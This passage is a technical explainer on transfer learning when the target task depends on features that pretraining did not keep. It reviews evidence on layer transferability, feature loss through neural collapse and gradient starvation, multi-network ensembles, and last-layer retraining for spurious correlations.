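# Transfer learning when the target depends on features that training ignored

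## How transfer learning works and when the needed feature is missing

Transfer learning takes a machine learning model built for one purpose and reuses it for another. The *source* is the task and data the model first trains on, and the *target* is the task and data it has to handle afterwards. People usually use transfer learning because they have too few labelled examples. A hospital with a few hundred annotated X-rays cannot train a large image network on them, but it can adapt a network that already sorts a million everyday photographs into categories. Practitioners call the first round of training, which is usually much larger, *pretraining*.

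This often works, but sometimes it fails even after a good deal of retraining. Suppose the target task is to tell from a photograph of a button and its buttonhole whether the button is fastened. A network that has learned to name objects very likely has features that respond to buttons. But a button has the same name whether or not it is fastened, so nothing in the source task rewarded the network for registering that cloth hides part of the button, or that one edge of the shirt lies over the other and pulls a little. The network could be excellent at detecting buttons and still have no features that help it tell whether one is fastened.

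Fastened versus unfastened is a *distinction*, a difference between inputs in the world. A *feature* is a quantity inside the model that responds to some distinction. The target task depends on this distinction, but training on the source task did not require a feature for it. It isn't obvious whether the model built one anyway, and researchers disagree about it.

### Adapting a pretrained model

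A neural network computes in layers, each working on the output of the layer below. Cut the network at some layer, and everything it has computed for an input by that point is its *representation* of the input. Whatever turns the representation into an answer is the *readout*. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, write the simplest case, where the readout is one linear layer, as

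f(x) = γᵀφ(x; θ)

Here φ is the list of features, θ is the set of weights that produce them, and γ holds one weight per feature. Pretraining sets θ and γ together. When the task changes, the engineer must discard γ because the old outputs no longer apply. For example, a model used in a shirt factory doesn't need an output for "terrier". The engineer must also decide how much of θ to change.

In *linear probing*, the engineer freezes the representation and fits a new readout γ on target examples. This takes little compute and few labels, but it can only reweight features that are already there. (Researchers also use linear probes to test what a representation encodes.) *Fine-tuning* continues training on target data, either for the upper layers alone or for the whole network. It can build new features, but it adjusts many more weights and so is more likely to memorise a small dataset. The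 engineer can also attach the new readout to an earlier layer, before later layers have transformed the information. Which layers to retrain depends largely on how many target labels there are.

A linear probe can solve the button task only if some weighted sum of the frozen features separates fastened from unfastened. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) describes a case in which no readout, linear or not, can be fully correct. Let U(x) be the representation of input x and h(x) its correct target answer. If two inputs have U(x₁) = U(x₂) but h(x₁) ≠ h(x₂), a readout that receives only U must give both the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. The representation then has a *missing feature* in the strict sense, meaning one that the target needs and that no readout can recover from the representation.

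Real networks seldom map two different photographs to exactly the same numbers, so a "missing" feature is usually one encoded too weakly to find with the labels available. An experiment by Meng and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained some encoders on a source task alone and others with an added objective that kept certain distinctions easy to recover. On new tasks that needed those distinctions, the second group scored 0.17 higher when there were one to sixteen labelled examples of each state to distinguish. With the full set of target labels, the gap shrank to 0.02, and its confidence interval included zero.

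An *unused feature* is a different fault, in which the readout could recover the feature but the feature does not affect the answer. Information can also be present in a representation without a readout being able to recover it. Meng and colleagues also took a frozen representation and reversibly scrambled its coordinates. The score on new tasks stayed at 0.41 when all images shared one scrambling but fell to 0.015 when each image had a different one. Undoing the scrambling restored the score. Ordinary networks don't scramble their own coordinates image by image, so this result shows only that such a gap is possible.

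There is also the question of what counts as failure. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, compare the transferred model with one of the same design that starts from random weights and sees only the target data:

T = E[R_scratch − R_transfer]

R is the error on fresh target inputs, and the average is over possible target training sets. When T is below zero, pretraining has hurt performance, which is called *negative transfer*. A missing feature doesn't always cause negative transfer. With only forty labelled photographs, a network trained from scratch will also do badly on buttons, and the pretrained network may do better yet still be useless to the shirt factory. Negative transfer is more likely when target data are plentiful and the representation stays frozen, because the network trained from scratch can then learn the feature that the frozen representation lacks.

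### General early layers, specialised late ones

According to the standard explanation, transfer works because early layers compute features that nearly every visual task needs, such as edges and patches of colour, while late layers compute features particular to the source task. On this account, the button network detects edges and curves well but lacks some feature computed in later layers.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) provided the classic evidence in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*. They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, added new layers on top and trained those on B. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Copying three reduced accuracy slightly, and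 copying four or more reduced it further. Features transferred less well when the categories were instead split into man-made and natural things, which have less in common.

As a control, they copied layers from the B network, froze them and retrained the remaining layers on B. Specialisation could not hurt accuracy because the task was the same, but accuracy still fell when the network was split in the middle. Neighbouring layers had adapted to one another during joint training, and the new upper layers could not relearn the fit. In the transfer from A to B, this broken co-adaptation explained most of the drop in accuracy at layers three to five, and specialisation dominated only at layers six and seven. A poor score on frozen features is therefore not enough to show that a feature is missing. Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the drop, and the A-to-B networks then beat networks trained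 only on B by 1.6 percent on average.

Some of the benefit of pretraining has little to do with visual features. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang cut target images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but preserves pixel values. As the blocks got smaller, the accuracy advantage of ImageNet pretraining shrank for photographs and clip art, as expected if the network was reusing visual features, but not for rough hand-drawn sketches. Even when individual pixels were shuffled, pretrained networks kept learning at a fairly steady speed, while networks trained from scratch slowed badly. Neyshabur and colleagues attributed the remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the data. Fast convergence in a pretrained button classifier is therefore very weak evidence that it contains a feature for fastening.

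More recent work keeps the outline of this account but changes its practical lesson, because the most useful layer for a new task is often somewhere in the middle. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last, with average gains between 2 and 16 percent. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the results inflates these gains somewhat, but is unlikely to explain the largest ones. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) collects similar findings from image and video models, including networks trained to colour in black-and-white pictures, whose middle layers work best for classification. The effect also persists after fine-tuning. *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate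 Encoder Layers* (2025) found that, in models of chemical structure, fine-tuning only up to the best intermediate layer gave results 8.5 percent better on average than fine-tuning through the last layer, and helped in about 71 percent of the combinations of model and task.

In the case closest to the button, described in *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an image encoder to match pictures with captions, then froze it and tested each layer on other tasks. Intermediate layers matched or nearly matched specialist models at answering questions about images and at spatial tasks such as estimating depth, though the best layer differed from task to task. Performance fell quickly towards the output, and the last layer was very poor at locating the object that a phrase refers to. The decline was milder for tasks that resembled the pretraining. The late layers may be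 discarding features that the training objective does not require, or, as Bolya and colleagues put it, the network may have the features but fail to deliver them at the output. Either way, a feature missing from the last layer may still be present elsewhere in the network.

Nobody has a dependable way to find the right layer without target labels. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured the geometry of each layer in seven video and multimodal models, for example how many dimensions the data effectively occupy. No single measure consistently predicted which layer would do best.

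### How the relevant distinctions can differ

"The target needs something the source did not teach" covers at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

In the button case, the target label depends on whether the buttons are fastened, but the source labels did not. Training on the source task therefore put no pressure on the network to represent the difference and no particular pressure on it to remove it.

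Two features may also coincide throughout the source but not in the target. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give an example in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Points in a square are labelled 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. All source points lie in the upper-left or lower-right quarter, so "left means 1" is as accurate as "up means 1", and a model may learn either. All target points lie in the other two quarters, where "left means 1" is always wrong. The equivalent for buttons would be a source in which every fastened shirt is on a person and every open one is on a hanger.

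A feature's relation to the label can also reverse. A network trained on American photographs to tell whether a light switch is on will learn that up means on, but in Britain up usually means off. The network already has the feature it needs, and a new readout only has to flip a sign. More commonly, the feature that reverses is in the background. Yang and colleagues describe a bird classifier that uses water in the background to recognise waterbirds. If most waterbirds in the target stand on land, the background suggests the wrong label for them. The shape of the bird is a *core feature*, whose link to the label holds in the target, and the water is a *spurious feature*, whose link holds only in the source.

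The field has an established vocabulary for differences between source and target. Write p for source probabilities and q for target ones, x for the input and y for the label. The definitions in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) are the common ones:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the label given the input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) has the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night.
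- Label shift, or prior probability shift: the proportions of the labels change, q(y) ≠ p(y), but the inputs within each label do not. A batch with more open shirts in it, otherwise like the old ones, would qualify.
- Concept shift: the inputs stay the same, but the label given the input changes, q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). The light switch is roughly this.

These definitions fall short because they don't mention the model's features. The button task is closest to concept shift, since the photographs are the same and only the labels are new. But "is the button red?" would be just as much a concept shift, and an object classifier may well have the colour features needed to answer it. Tahir and colleagues study this setting, with one distribution of inputs and two labelling functions, and prove that standard measures of distance between source and target data need not track how well transfer works. In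 their theory, the relevant measure is how well the pretrained features can express the target function.

In the square example, the label given the full input never changes, so the shift is covariate shift. But if the representation keeps only the horizontal coordinate, points on the left have label 1 in training and label 0 in the target, which is complete concept shift. Johansson and colleagues show more generally that covariate shift can hold for the inputs and fail for the representation, and that it is guaranteed to hold for the representation only when the representation is invertible, meaning that it loses no information. The waterbirds example is similar, with covariate shift in whole images but a reversal if one looks only at the background.

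Concept shift is also hard to measure in this case. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the usual measure averages the disagreement |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| between the source and target labelling functions, for example over the target inputs. If those inputs never occur in the source, f_S has no determinate value there, so the average is arbitrary. Their solution pairs source inputs mostly with nearby target inputs and compares the labels within each pair. The result is well defined and can be estimated from samples, but it depends on what counts as nearby. For example, a fastened and an unfastened version of the same shirt are very close in raw pixels.

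### Four views of the failure

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, and later Yang and colleagues, argue that a single round of training keeps too few features, so a feature that a later task needs may be missing. Others hold that the feature usually survives but the readout uses it badly, so retraining only the last layer should help considerably. A third, more hopeful view, which Yang and colleagues call folklore, is that a model pretrained on enough varied data will already contain essentially every useful feature. A fourth view is that source data cannot reveal which features will matter. In the square, for example, nothing in the source data favours the rule that works over the rule that fails.

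These accounts can't all be complete, though more than one could be true of different networks. Much depends on whether training erases a distinction that the training task doesn't need, leaves it faint, or leaves it in a layer that the readout doesn't use. When a model gets the button wrong, can a new readout get it right from the same representation? If not, would broader pretraining have supplied the feature, and how many labelled buttons does it take to learn it afterwards? Could anyone have known, before seeing any shirts, that fastening was the feature to look for?

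## The view that training discards what its task does not need

Zhang and Bottou argue that a network can lose even features that help with its source task, if its other features already do the same job. The next task may need the lost features. On this view, the problem is training once on a single objective, and a larger network won't fix it.

### Why a single run keeps no spares

The argument needs a way to say what one representation has that another lacks. Zhang and Bottou decline to count information in the usual sense, because a representation that merely copies the pixels preserves all of it and is of little use to a simple readout. They treat a representation Φ as a set of features and score it by the lowest expected loss that a linear readout can reach with it on data from a distribution P:

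C*_P(Φ) = min_w E_P[ℓ(wᵀΦ(x), y)]

Adding features never raises this score, because the readout can give them zero weight. If adding Φ₁ to Φ₂ lowers the score, then Φ₁ has something that Φ₂ lacks.

The same network can be trained twice with different random seeds, which set things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. If both runs reach the lowest loss that any representation allows, joining the two representations can't reduce it further, so only for P can we conclude that neither has anything the other lacks. One network might recognise terriers by their ears and the other by their coats. Either works on the source task, but only the second is much help if the target task is to grade coats.

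A feature that duplicates what the others provide doesn't lower the training loss, so weight decay, a small penalty on large weights that most training recipes include, may remove it. Zhang and Bottou trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and then used linear probing on the hundred categories of CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4 to 94.9 percent but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 49.7 to 29.2 percent. When they transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 instead, weight decay lowered target accuracy by only three points, perhaps because distinguishing a hundred categories requires more features.

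Weight decay doesn't always hurt transfer, though. In *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, Hedges (2025) trained small networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and newsgroup posts, then fine-tuned each on a small target set. In all three experiments, the best weight decay for transfer was stronger than the best for the source task, by a factor of about a thousand for the digits. Hedges also proves a version of this for linear regression. If the source solution is a vector w₀ and the part of the target solution that lies along it is ρw₀, with ρ between 0 and 1, then the source solution is too long a starting point, and a stronger penalty shortens it. Linear regression has no learned features to lose, so this effect is separate from the one Zhang and Bottou describe. These findings mean a result about weight decay and frozen features may not carry over to fine-tuning.

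### Two features and four small distributions

Yang and colleagues illustrate the argument with a toy example in which transfer ought to be easy. The source is a mixture that already contains the target, and source data are unlimited, so one would expect a network trained on the mixture to have the features that each part needs.

Every input in the example is one of four points, described by two features (φ₁, φ₂). Two points are labeled positive and two negative. Four distributions put different weights on these points, and the source is a mixture of all four. The last column shows the mixture when the distributions supply 40, 10, 30 and 20 percent of the data.

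| Point (φ₁, φ₂) | Label | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0) | + | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.325 |
| (−1, 0) | + | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.175 |
| (0, +1) | − | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.275 |
| (0, −1) | − | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.225 |

Each part is easy on its own because it contains only three of the points. In part 1, the rule "positive if φ₁ > 0.5" classifies every point correctly, and in part 2 the rule "positive if φ₁ < −0.5" does the same. Parts 3 and 4 have similar rules that use only φ₂.

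The mixture contains all four points, and no straight line separates the positive pair from the negative pair. A linear classifier does best by misclassifying only the point with the least weight, here (−1, 0). The rule "positive if φ₁ > 0.5" does this, with an error of 17.5 percent, and it doesn't use φ₂. If the network keeps only the feature it uses, it keeps φ₁.

If we freeze φ₁ and fit a new linear readout to each part, parts 1 and 2 are still solvable. In part 3, the positive points sit at φ₁ = −1 and φ₁ = +1, and the negative point sits at 0. A linear readout of one feature is a single threshold, so it gets at least a quarter of the data wrong. Part 4 fails in the same way. If part 3 had made up 40 percent of the data and the others 20 percent each, the lightest point would have been (0, −1), and the network would have kept φ₂ and failed on parts 1 and 2. A modest change in the data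 mix, which nobody chose with the target in mind, therefore changes which tasks the network can later do.

How much this proves depends on three assumptions. The first is that the network learns only one feature. Accuracy alone doesn't exclude φ₂, because a readout that also gave it a small weight would classify the same three points correctly. Yang and colleagues appeal to a *sparsity bias*, a tendency of training with large steps, early stopping and weight decay to keep few features. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the correct label. In this mixture, a small weight on φ₂ would lower the cross-entropy a little, because (0, +1) is heavier than (0, −1). Yang and colleagues also prove that a feature correlated with the label in one part stays correlated with it in almost every mixture. So φ₂ is nearly always slightly useful in training, and the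 bias has to be fairly strong to exclude it.

The second assumption is that some training error remains. A classifier that got every point of the mixture right would also get every part right, leaving nothing to transfer. Yang and colleagues think networks rarely fit a realistic mixture this well and are more likely to neglect the parts with little weight. The button task doesn't need this assumption, since a network can name every object in its training set correctly and still have no feature for fastening.

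The third concerns fine-tuning, which can in principle build new features. Yang and colleagues argue that it moves the weights so little that a first-order approximation around the pretrained weights w is good enough:

f(x; w′) ≈ f(x; w) + Σⱼ (w′ⱼ − wⱼ) ∂f/∂wⱼ(x; w)

The derivatives on the right depend only on the pretrained network. They act as a fixed list of features, and fine-tuning only chooses a coefficient for each. If no combination of these features fits the target, fine-tuning can't fit it either. But the list has one feature for every weight in the network, millions in all, whereas the last layer usually has a few thousand. A feature missing from the last layer may well be on the longer list. The approximation also fails if fine-tuning moves the weights far from their pretrained values.

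The choice of a linear readout also matters. In the toy example, φ₁ is enough to label all four points, because the positive ones are exactly those where φ₁ isn't zero. A readout that could take an absolute value would solve every part. The network no longer has the feature in a form that a linear readout can use.

### Four networks against one

If separate runs keep different features, joining their representations should help little on the source task and a lot on other tasks. Zhang and Bottou tested this with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. They trained several copies on ImageNet with the same data and settings but different seeds, concatenated their last-layer features, and fitted a linear readout to them. The main target was iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs sorted by species. The table gives accuracy in percent.

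| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5M | 75.58 | 37.91 | 73.23 |
| One, twice as wide | 93.9M | 77.58 | 37.34 | 72.65 |
| One, four times as wide | 375M | 78.46 | 38.71 | 74.81 |
| Four joined, trained together | 94M | 75.62 | 41.89 | 74.06 |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 94M | 78.15 | 46.55 | 78.19 |
| Ten trained separately, then joined | 235M | 78.36 | 49.65 | 79.61 |

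Four separate networks score only slightly higher than one network of equal size on ImageNet, but more than nine points higher on iNaturalist. The number of features going into the readout doesn't explain this. A network four times as wide has as many features as four ResNet-50s and four times their parameters, yet it gains less than a point on iNaturalist over a single ResNet-50. Some of the advantage may come from averaging out noise, as in any ensemble, since joining four networks also adds 2.6 points over a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where new features should matter least. But the gain on iNaturalist is more than three times as large.

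The fourth row is the most informative. Its network has the same architecture as the fifth row's, but Zhang and Bottou trained the four parts together as one network, and it does almost five points worse on iNaturalist. When they tested each part separately on ImageNet, one reached 74 percent, another 9 percent, and the remaining two less than 1 percent. One part had learned to do the task and the others had learned almost nothing, so a single training run left plenty of capacity for more features unused.

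A single training run may learn useful features and later drop them. In another experiment, Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of a network during one run with large steps and concatenated them. On new categories with one or five examples each, the combined snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks and clearly better than the best single snapshot.

Yang and colleagues held the amount of training roughly fixed instead of the size. They compared one ResNet-50 trained for 450,000 steps with five trained for 80,000 steps each. The single network scored 78.4 percent on ImageNet and the five together 77.8 percent, but on iNaturalist the five scored 46.2 percent and the single network 33.7 percent. Combining the five gives a better representation without extra training, though running them takes about five times as much computation. It also gives the readout five times as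 many features. Yang and colleagues don't report how well a single network stopped at 80,000 steps transfers, so part of the gain could come from stopping early.

One way to check whether labels cause the problem is to repeat the comparison with a *self-supervised* method, meaning one that needs no labels. Zhang and Bottou did this with SimSiam, which trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture. They trained on CIFAR-10 and probed on CIFAR-100. Two networks trained together scored 55.7 percent, well below the 59.4 percent of two trained separately. With four networks, training together did slightly better, at 64.4 against 63.1 percent. An objective that goes beyond naming pictures can apparently fill a larger network with useful features in one run, at least sometimes. Zhang and Bottou also trained one small network to reproduce the features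 of ten separate ones. It reached 61.4 percent, compared with 55.3 for the same architecture trained in the ordinary way, so the small network could hold more useful features than ordinary training gave it.

Fine-tuning reduces the joined networks' lead on iNaturalist from more than nine points with frozen features to less than two. The double-width network reached 66.7 percent after fine-tuning. The four joined networks reached 68.4 percent when Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned each one separately, joined them afterwards and trained a final readout, but only 64.5 percent when fine-tuned together. Zhang and Bottou take this last result as more evidence that a single run removes features from a rich representation. They may be right, but the single network could learn most of what it lacked for iNaturalist from that dataset's own training images.

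All these experiments examine the last layer. They show that separate runs end with different features there, but not whether a lost feature is still present in an earlier layer. They also don't test a distinction like fastening, which is irrelevant to the source labels. Yang and colleagues cite other cases for their view, including genomic models that perform worse than small supervised networks and a gap that remains after retraining the last layer of a biased classifier.

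### How a feature gets lost

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which act at different stages of training.

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks to learn simple features first and rely on them where they suffice. If a network can identify a button by its round outline and four dark holes, the way the cloth folds around the button is of little use.

*Gradient starvation*, which Pezeshki and colleagues described in 2021, explains why the harder feature may never follow. Take a classifier that gives a positive label the probability p, and let y be 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. Under cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the readout weight on feature φⱼ is

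∂L/∂γⱼ = E[(p − y) φⱼ(x)]

Every feature's slope contains the same error term, p − y. At the start, p is about 0.5, so the error on a positive example has size 0.5. Once an easy feature has pushed p to 0.993, the error is 0.007, and every other feature gets about one seventieth of the original training signal, too little to grow much. This fits the result from the four networks trained together, where one learned the task and the other three hardly developed. The effect is worst when the easy feature is spurious, such as the water behind a waterbird, because the core feature then never gets a strong training signal.

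Starvation applies only to features that would have helped with the source task. Fastening would not have helped a network predict the label "button", so there was no training signal to use up. For a distinction like this, the question is whether anything removes the feature if it happens to be present.

*Neural collapse* would discard information that the training task does not need. Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a classifier trains for a long time, the last-layer representations of all the examples in a class converge on one point, and the points for different classes spread as far apart as they can. If the collapse is complete, every picture of a button has the same representation, whether the button is fastened or not, so no readout of that layer can distinguish fastened buttons from unfastened ones.

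Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, derive a milder version from first principles. They analyse a two-layer network after a single training step, in the limit where the network and the dataset are both very large. The features are then approximately

F(x) ≈ F₀(x) + s(x)

where F₀ is what the random starting weights compute and s is what training added. With two classes, s depends on the input only through βᵀx, where β is roughly the direction from the average of one class to the average of the other. If two pictures differ only at right angles to β, training has added nothing that separates them. Yoo and colleagues also looked at pairs of new classes that the network never trained on. If both resemble the same training class, they become harder to separate the more they resemble it. Fastened and unfastened buttons are such a pair, since both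 look like the class "button". But F₀ is still there, and random features can separate inputs to some extent. One training step leaves them mostly intact, and the theory doesn't cover what thousands of steps would do to them.

Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, studies representations that keep only what the source objective requires. If the objective is to pick the likelier of two labels, such a representation can merge an input whose probability of being positive is 0.51 with one where it is 0.99. The representation will then fail on a later task that requires the probability itself, and Sevetlidis proves that the expected extra loss equals the information about the label that was lost in the merging. The same problem arises for any later task that needs finer distinctions than the source task did. But the general argument also has a gap, because low source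 loss doesn't force a representation to be minimal, as Sevetlidis points out. A network can solve its task perfectly and still carry any number of extra features. Any discarding must therefore come from something else in training, and experiments are needed to measure how thorough it is.

### Tighter classes and worse transfer

If collapse is what removes features, then training methods that pack each class more tightly should transfer worse. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested nine loss functions by training eight ResNet-50s with each on ImageNet. They measured how tightly the classes were packed with

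R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

where d_within is the average distance between the representations of two images in the same class, and d_total is the average over all pairs. The distance here is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. An R² of 1 means that each class has collapsed completely.

Plain softmax cross-entropy, the usual choice, had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine losses but the best features for most other tasks. The table compares it with two of the alternatives. The last two columns give linear-probe accuracy on identifying dishes and car models.

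| Loss | R² | ImageNet | Food | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 |

Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. Because the losses differ in many ways, Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting, the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6 percent, but class separation (R²) rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1 to 25.7 percent.

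Tight classes did help when the target shared categories with the source. Plain softmax fell slightly behind most of the alternatives on only one dataset, which covers cat and dog breeds, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet categories. Networks with tighter classes were also better at relearning the ImageNet categories from a few examples. Kornblith and colleagues describe the features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. Differences between photographs of one car model don't help a network name the model, but some of them are needed to tell whether the car's door is open.

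When they fine-tuned the networks, the difference nearly disappeared. Average accuracy over the eight target datasets ranged from 85.1 to 86.4 percent across all nine losses. On cars, the squared-error network went from 15.3 percent with frozen features to 91.4 percent, level with softmax at 91.3. The difference probably shrank because the losses had changed only about the last third of the network, and the late layers change a great deal in fine-tuning anyway. Given enough labels, the network could use the layers below the last one to rebuild what collapse had removed from it.

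Later tests of the same trade-off found the same direction of effect but less consistent sizes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories and probed them on eight other datasets. Within one network, VGG17, the more collapsed layers transferred worse, with a correlation of −0.60. Later layers also differ from earlier ones in other ways, so the researchers intervened on collapse directly by adding a loss term that pushes neighbouring representations apart and moving the collapse into extra layers, which they discarded before transfer. Average error on the new datasets fell from 49.5 to 41.9 percent for VGG17, from 49.4 to 47.7 percent for a ResNet-18, and only from 52.7 to 52.6 percent for a small vision transformer.

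Even the large gain for VGG17 may have little to do with reduced collapse. Harun and colleagues had also replaced batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales features using the statistics of each batch of images, with an alternative that doesn't depend on the batch. When they restored batch normalisation and kept their other changes, the error was 52.0 percent, higher than the unmodified network's, even though the classes were less collapsed by their main measure.

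Collapse isn't harmful in itself, either. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained models transfer better when their representations tightly pack each class of the *target* dataset. For example, any model that's good at telling fastened buttons from unfastened ones will pack the fastened ones together. The paper also proposes that self-supervised models need this packing only along the directions that separate the classes, which would leave variation in other directions available for other tasks.

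### When fine-tuning doesn't make up the difference

Kornblith and colleagues tested their fine-tuned networks on new pictures from the same categories used in fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used a harder test. They pretrained 278 small transformers, which differed only in their random seed, on statements of facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appear only as strings of characters, so a network has to infer their locations from the statements. They then fine-tuned each network to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

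After pretraining, all 278 networks had losses within 5 percent of one another. After fine-tuning, the median network got 89 percent right on new examples of the kind it had trained on. On the mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent, and only 15 networks reached 30 percent. Pretraining loss was little help in finding those 15. Meng and colleagues likewise found that image encoders with almost equal source scores, 0.004 apart on average, can differ widely in how well they can be reused.

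Yang and Park then tested whether the representation was the cause. They trained two of the poor networks to match a good network's internal activations on ordinary pretraining text, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28 and 27 percent. Training them to match the good network's outputs instead left accuracy at 7 percent. In another experiment, no pretraining statement linked a city in the Americas with one elsewhere, and the networks formed two separate maps. In 25 attempts, fine-tuning on statements that linked the groups never joined the maps well enough to pass the test. Copying the activations of a network trained on both groups together raised accuracy well above chance.

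This is stronger support for Zhang and Bottou than their own fine-tuning results, though it comes mainly from very small models of an artificial world. Yang and Park also repeated the copying experiment in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In the smaller one, accuracy on questions that require combining two facts in new ways rose from 26 to 40 percent, and only copying the deep layers helped. Fine-tuning can evidently hide a poor representation as long as the test resembles the target data. For example, a network that learned to identify fastenings from forty photographs of shirts might do well on other shirts but fail on raincoats.

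The random seed may matter less when a network is first trained on more tasks. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) compared small networks trained on one task with networks trained on several at once, and found that the multi-task networks' representations were more alike from seed to seed. The lowest similarity among the multi-task networks was 0.89, on a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and scale. But Yang and Park's networks had trained on seven tasks, and their accuracy after fine-tuning still varied sevenfold. Two representations can be very similar overall and still differ in a respect that a later task depends on.

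## The view that the features survive and the last layer misuses them

A network that fails on the target may still have the features it needs but give the wrong features too much weight in its last layer. If so, the remedy is to fit a new linear readout, which takes only minutes.

### A readout fitted with access to the test domain

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) tested this view directly in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. The benchmarks they used contain the same categories of object in several *domains*, sets of data that differ in style or origin, such as photographs, clip art and paintings. A network trains on every domain but one and then classifies pictures from the one left out, where its accuracy usually drops. It may have learned the wrong features or combined good ones badly.

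To separate these explanations, Rosenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the training domains by minimising the average loss over all examples (*empirical risk minimisation*). They then froze the features and fitted a linear readout on all the domains, including the one left out of training. They call this "cheating" because labels from the test domain wouldn't normally be available, but they tested the readout on images they hadn't used to fit it. For comparison, they trained a whole network on all the domains.

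On several benchmarks from DomainBed, a standard collection, the new readout beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually matched retraining the whole network, sometimes beat it, and fell about five points short on only a few domains.

A linear readout with many features can fit almost anything, so the result might be weak evidence of what the network had learned. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked this by fitting a readout in the same way to the pretrained features, before any training on the benchmark. That readout wasn't reliably accurate, so training on the other domains must have built or strengthened features that the unseen domain needed.

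The experiment shows how well the features work when the readout is fit with labels from the target domain. By default DomainBed sets aside 80 percent of each domain for training, so the readout had plenty of target labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that a small number would be enough, but the experiment doesn't show this. They also proposed a method that uses no target labels. It rescales each training domain's features to a common mean and covariance, then fits one readout to all of them. On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, this raised accuracy by about three points in each style. In one domain of another benchmark, it lowered accuracy by almost four points. Good features may well be present, but most of the benefit seems to depend on having target labels to fit the readout.

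### Retraining the last layer on waterbirds

The best-known evidence comes from the waterbirds dataset, which consists of birds cut out of one set of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95 percent of the training images right, but every image in the two small groups wrong.

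*Worst-group accuracy* is designed to catch this. It is the accuracy in whichever group the classifier f handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min_g P(f(x) = y | x is in group g)

The background-only classifier scores zero by this measure.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, start with ordinary training. They take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tune it on all the training images, then discard its last layer and freeze the rest. Next they build a small balanced set from held-out images. They keep every image in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others, so the background no longer predicts the label. They run these images through the frozen network, put the features on a common scale, and fit a logistic regression by minimising

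Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ wᵀφ(xᵢ))) + λ‖w‖₁

Here φ(xᵢ) holds the frozen features of image i, yᵢ is +1 or −1, and w is the new readout. The last term penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, so the readout can drop features. Because the balanced set is small, Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random draws and average the weights.

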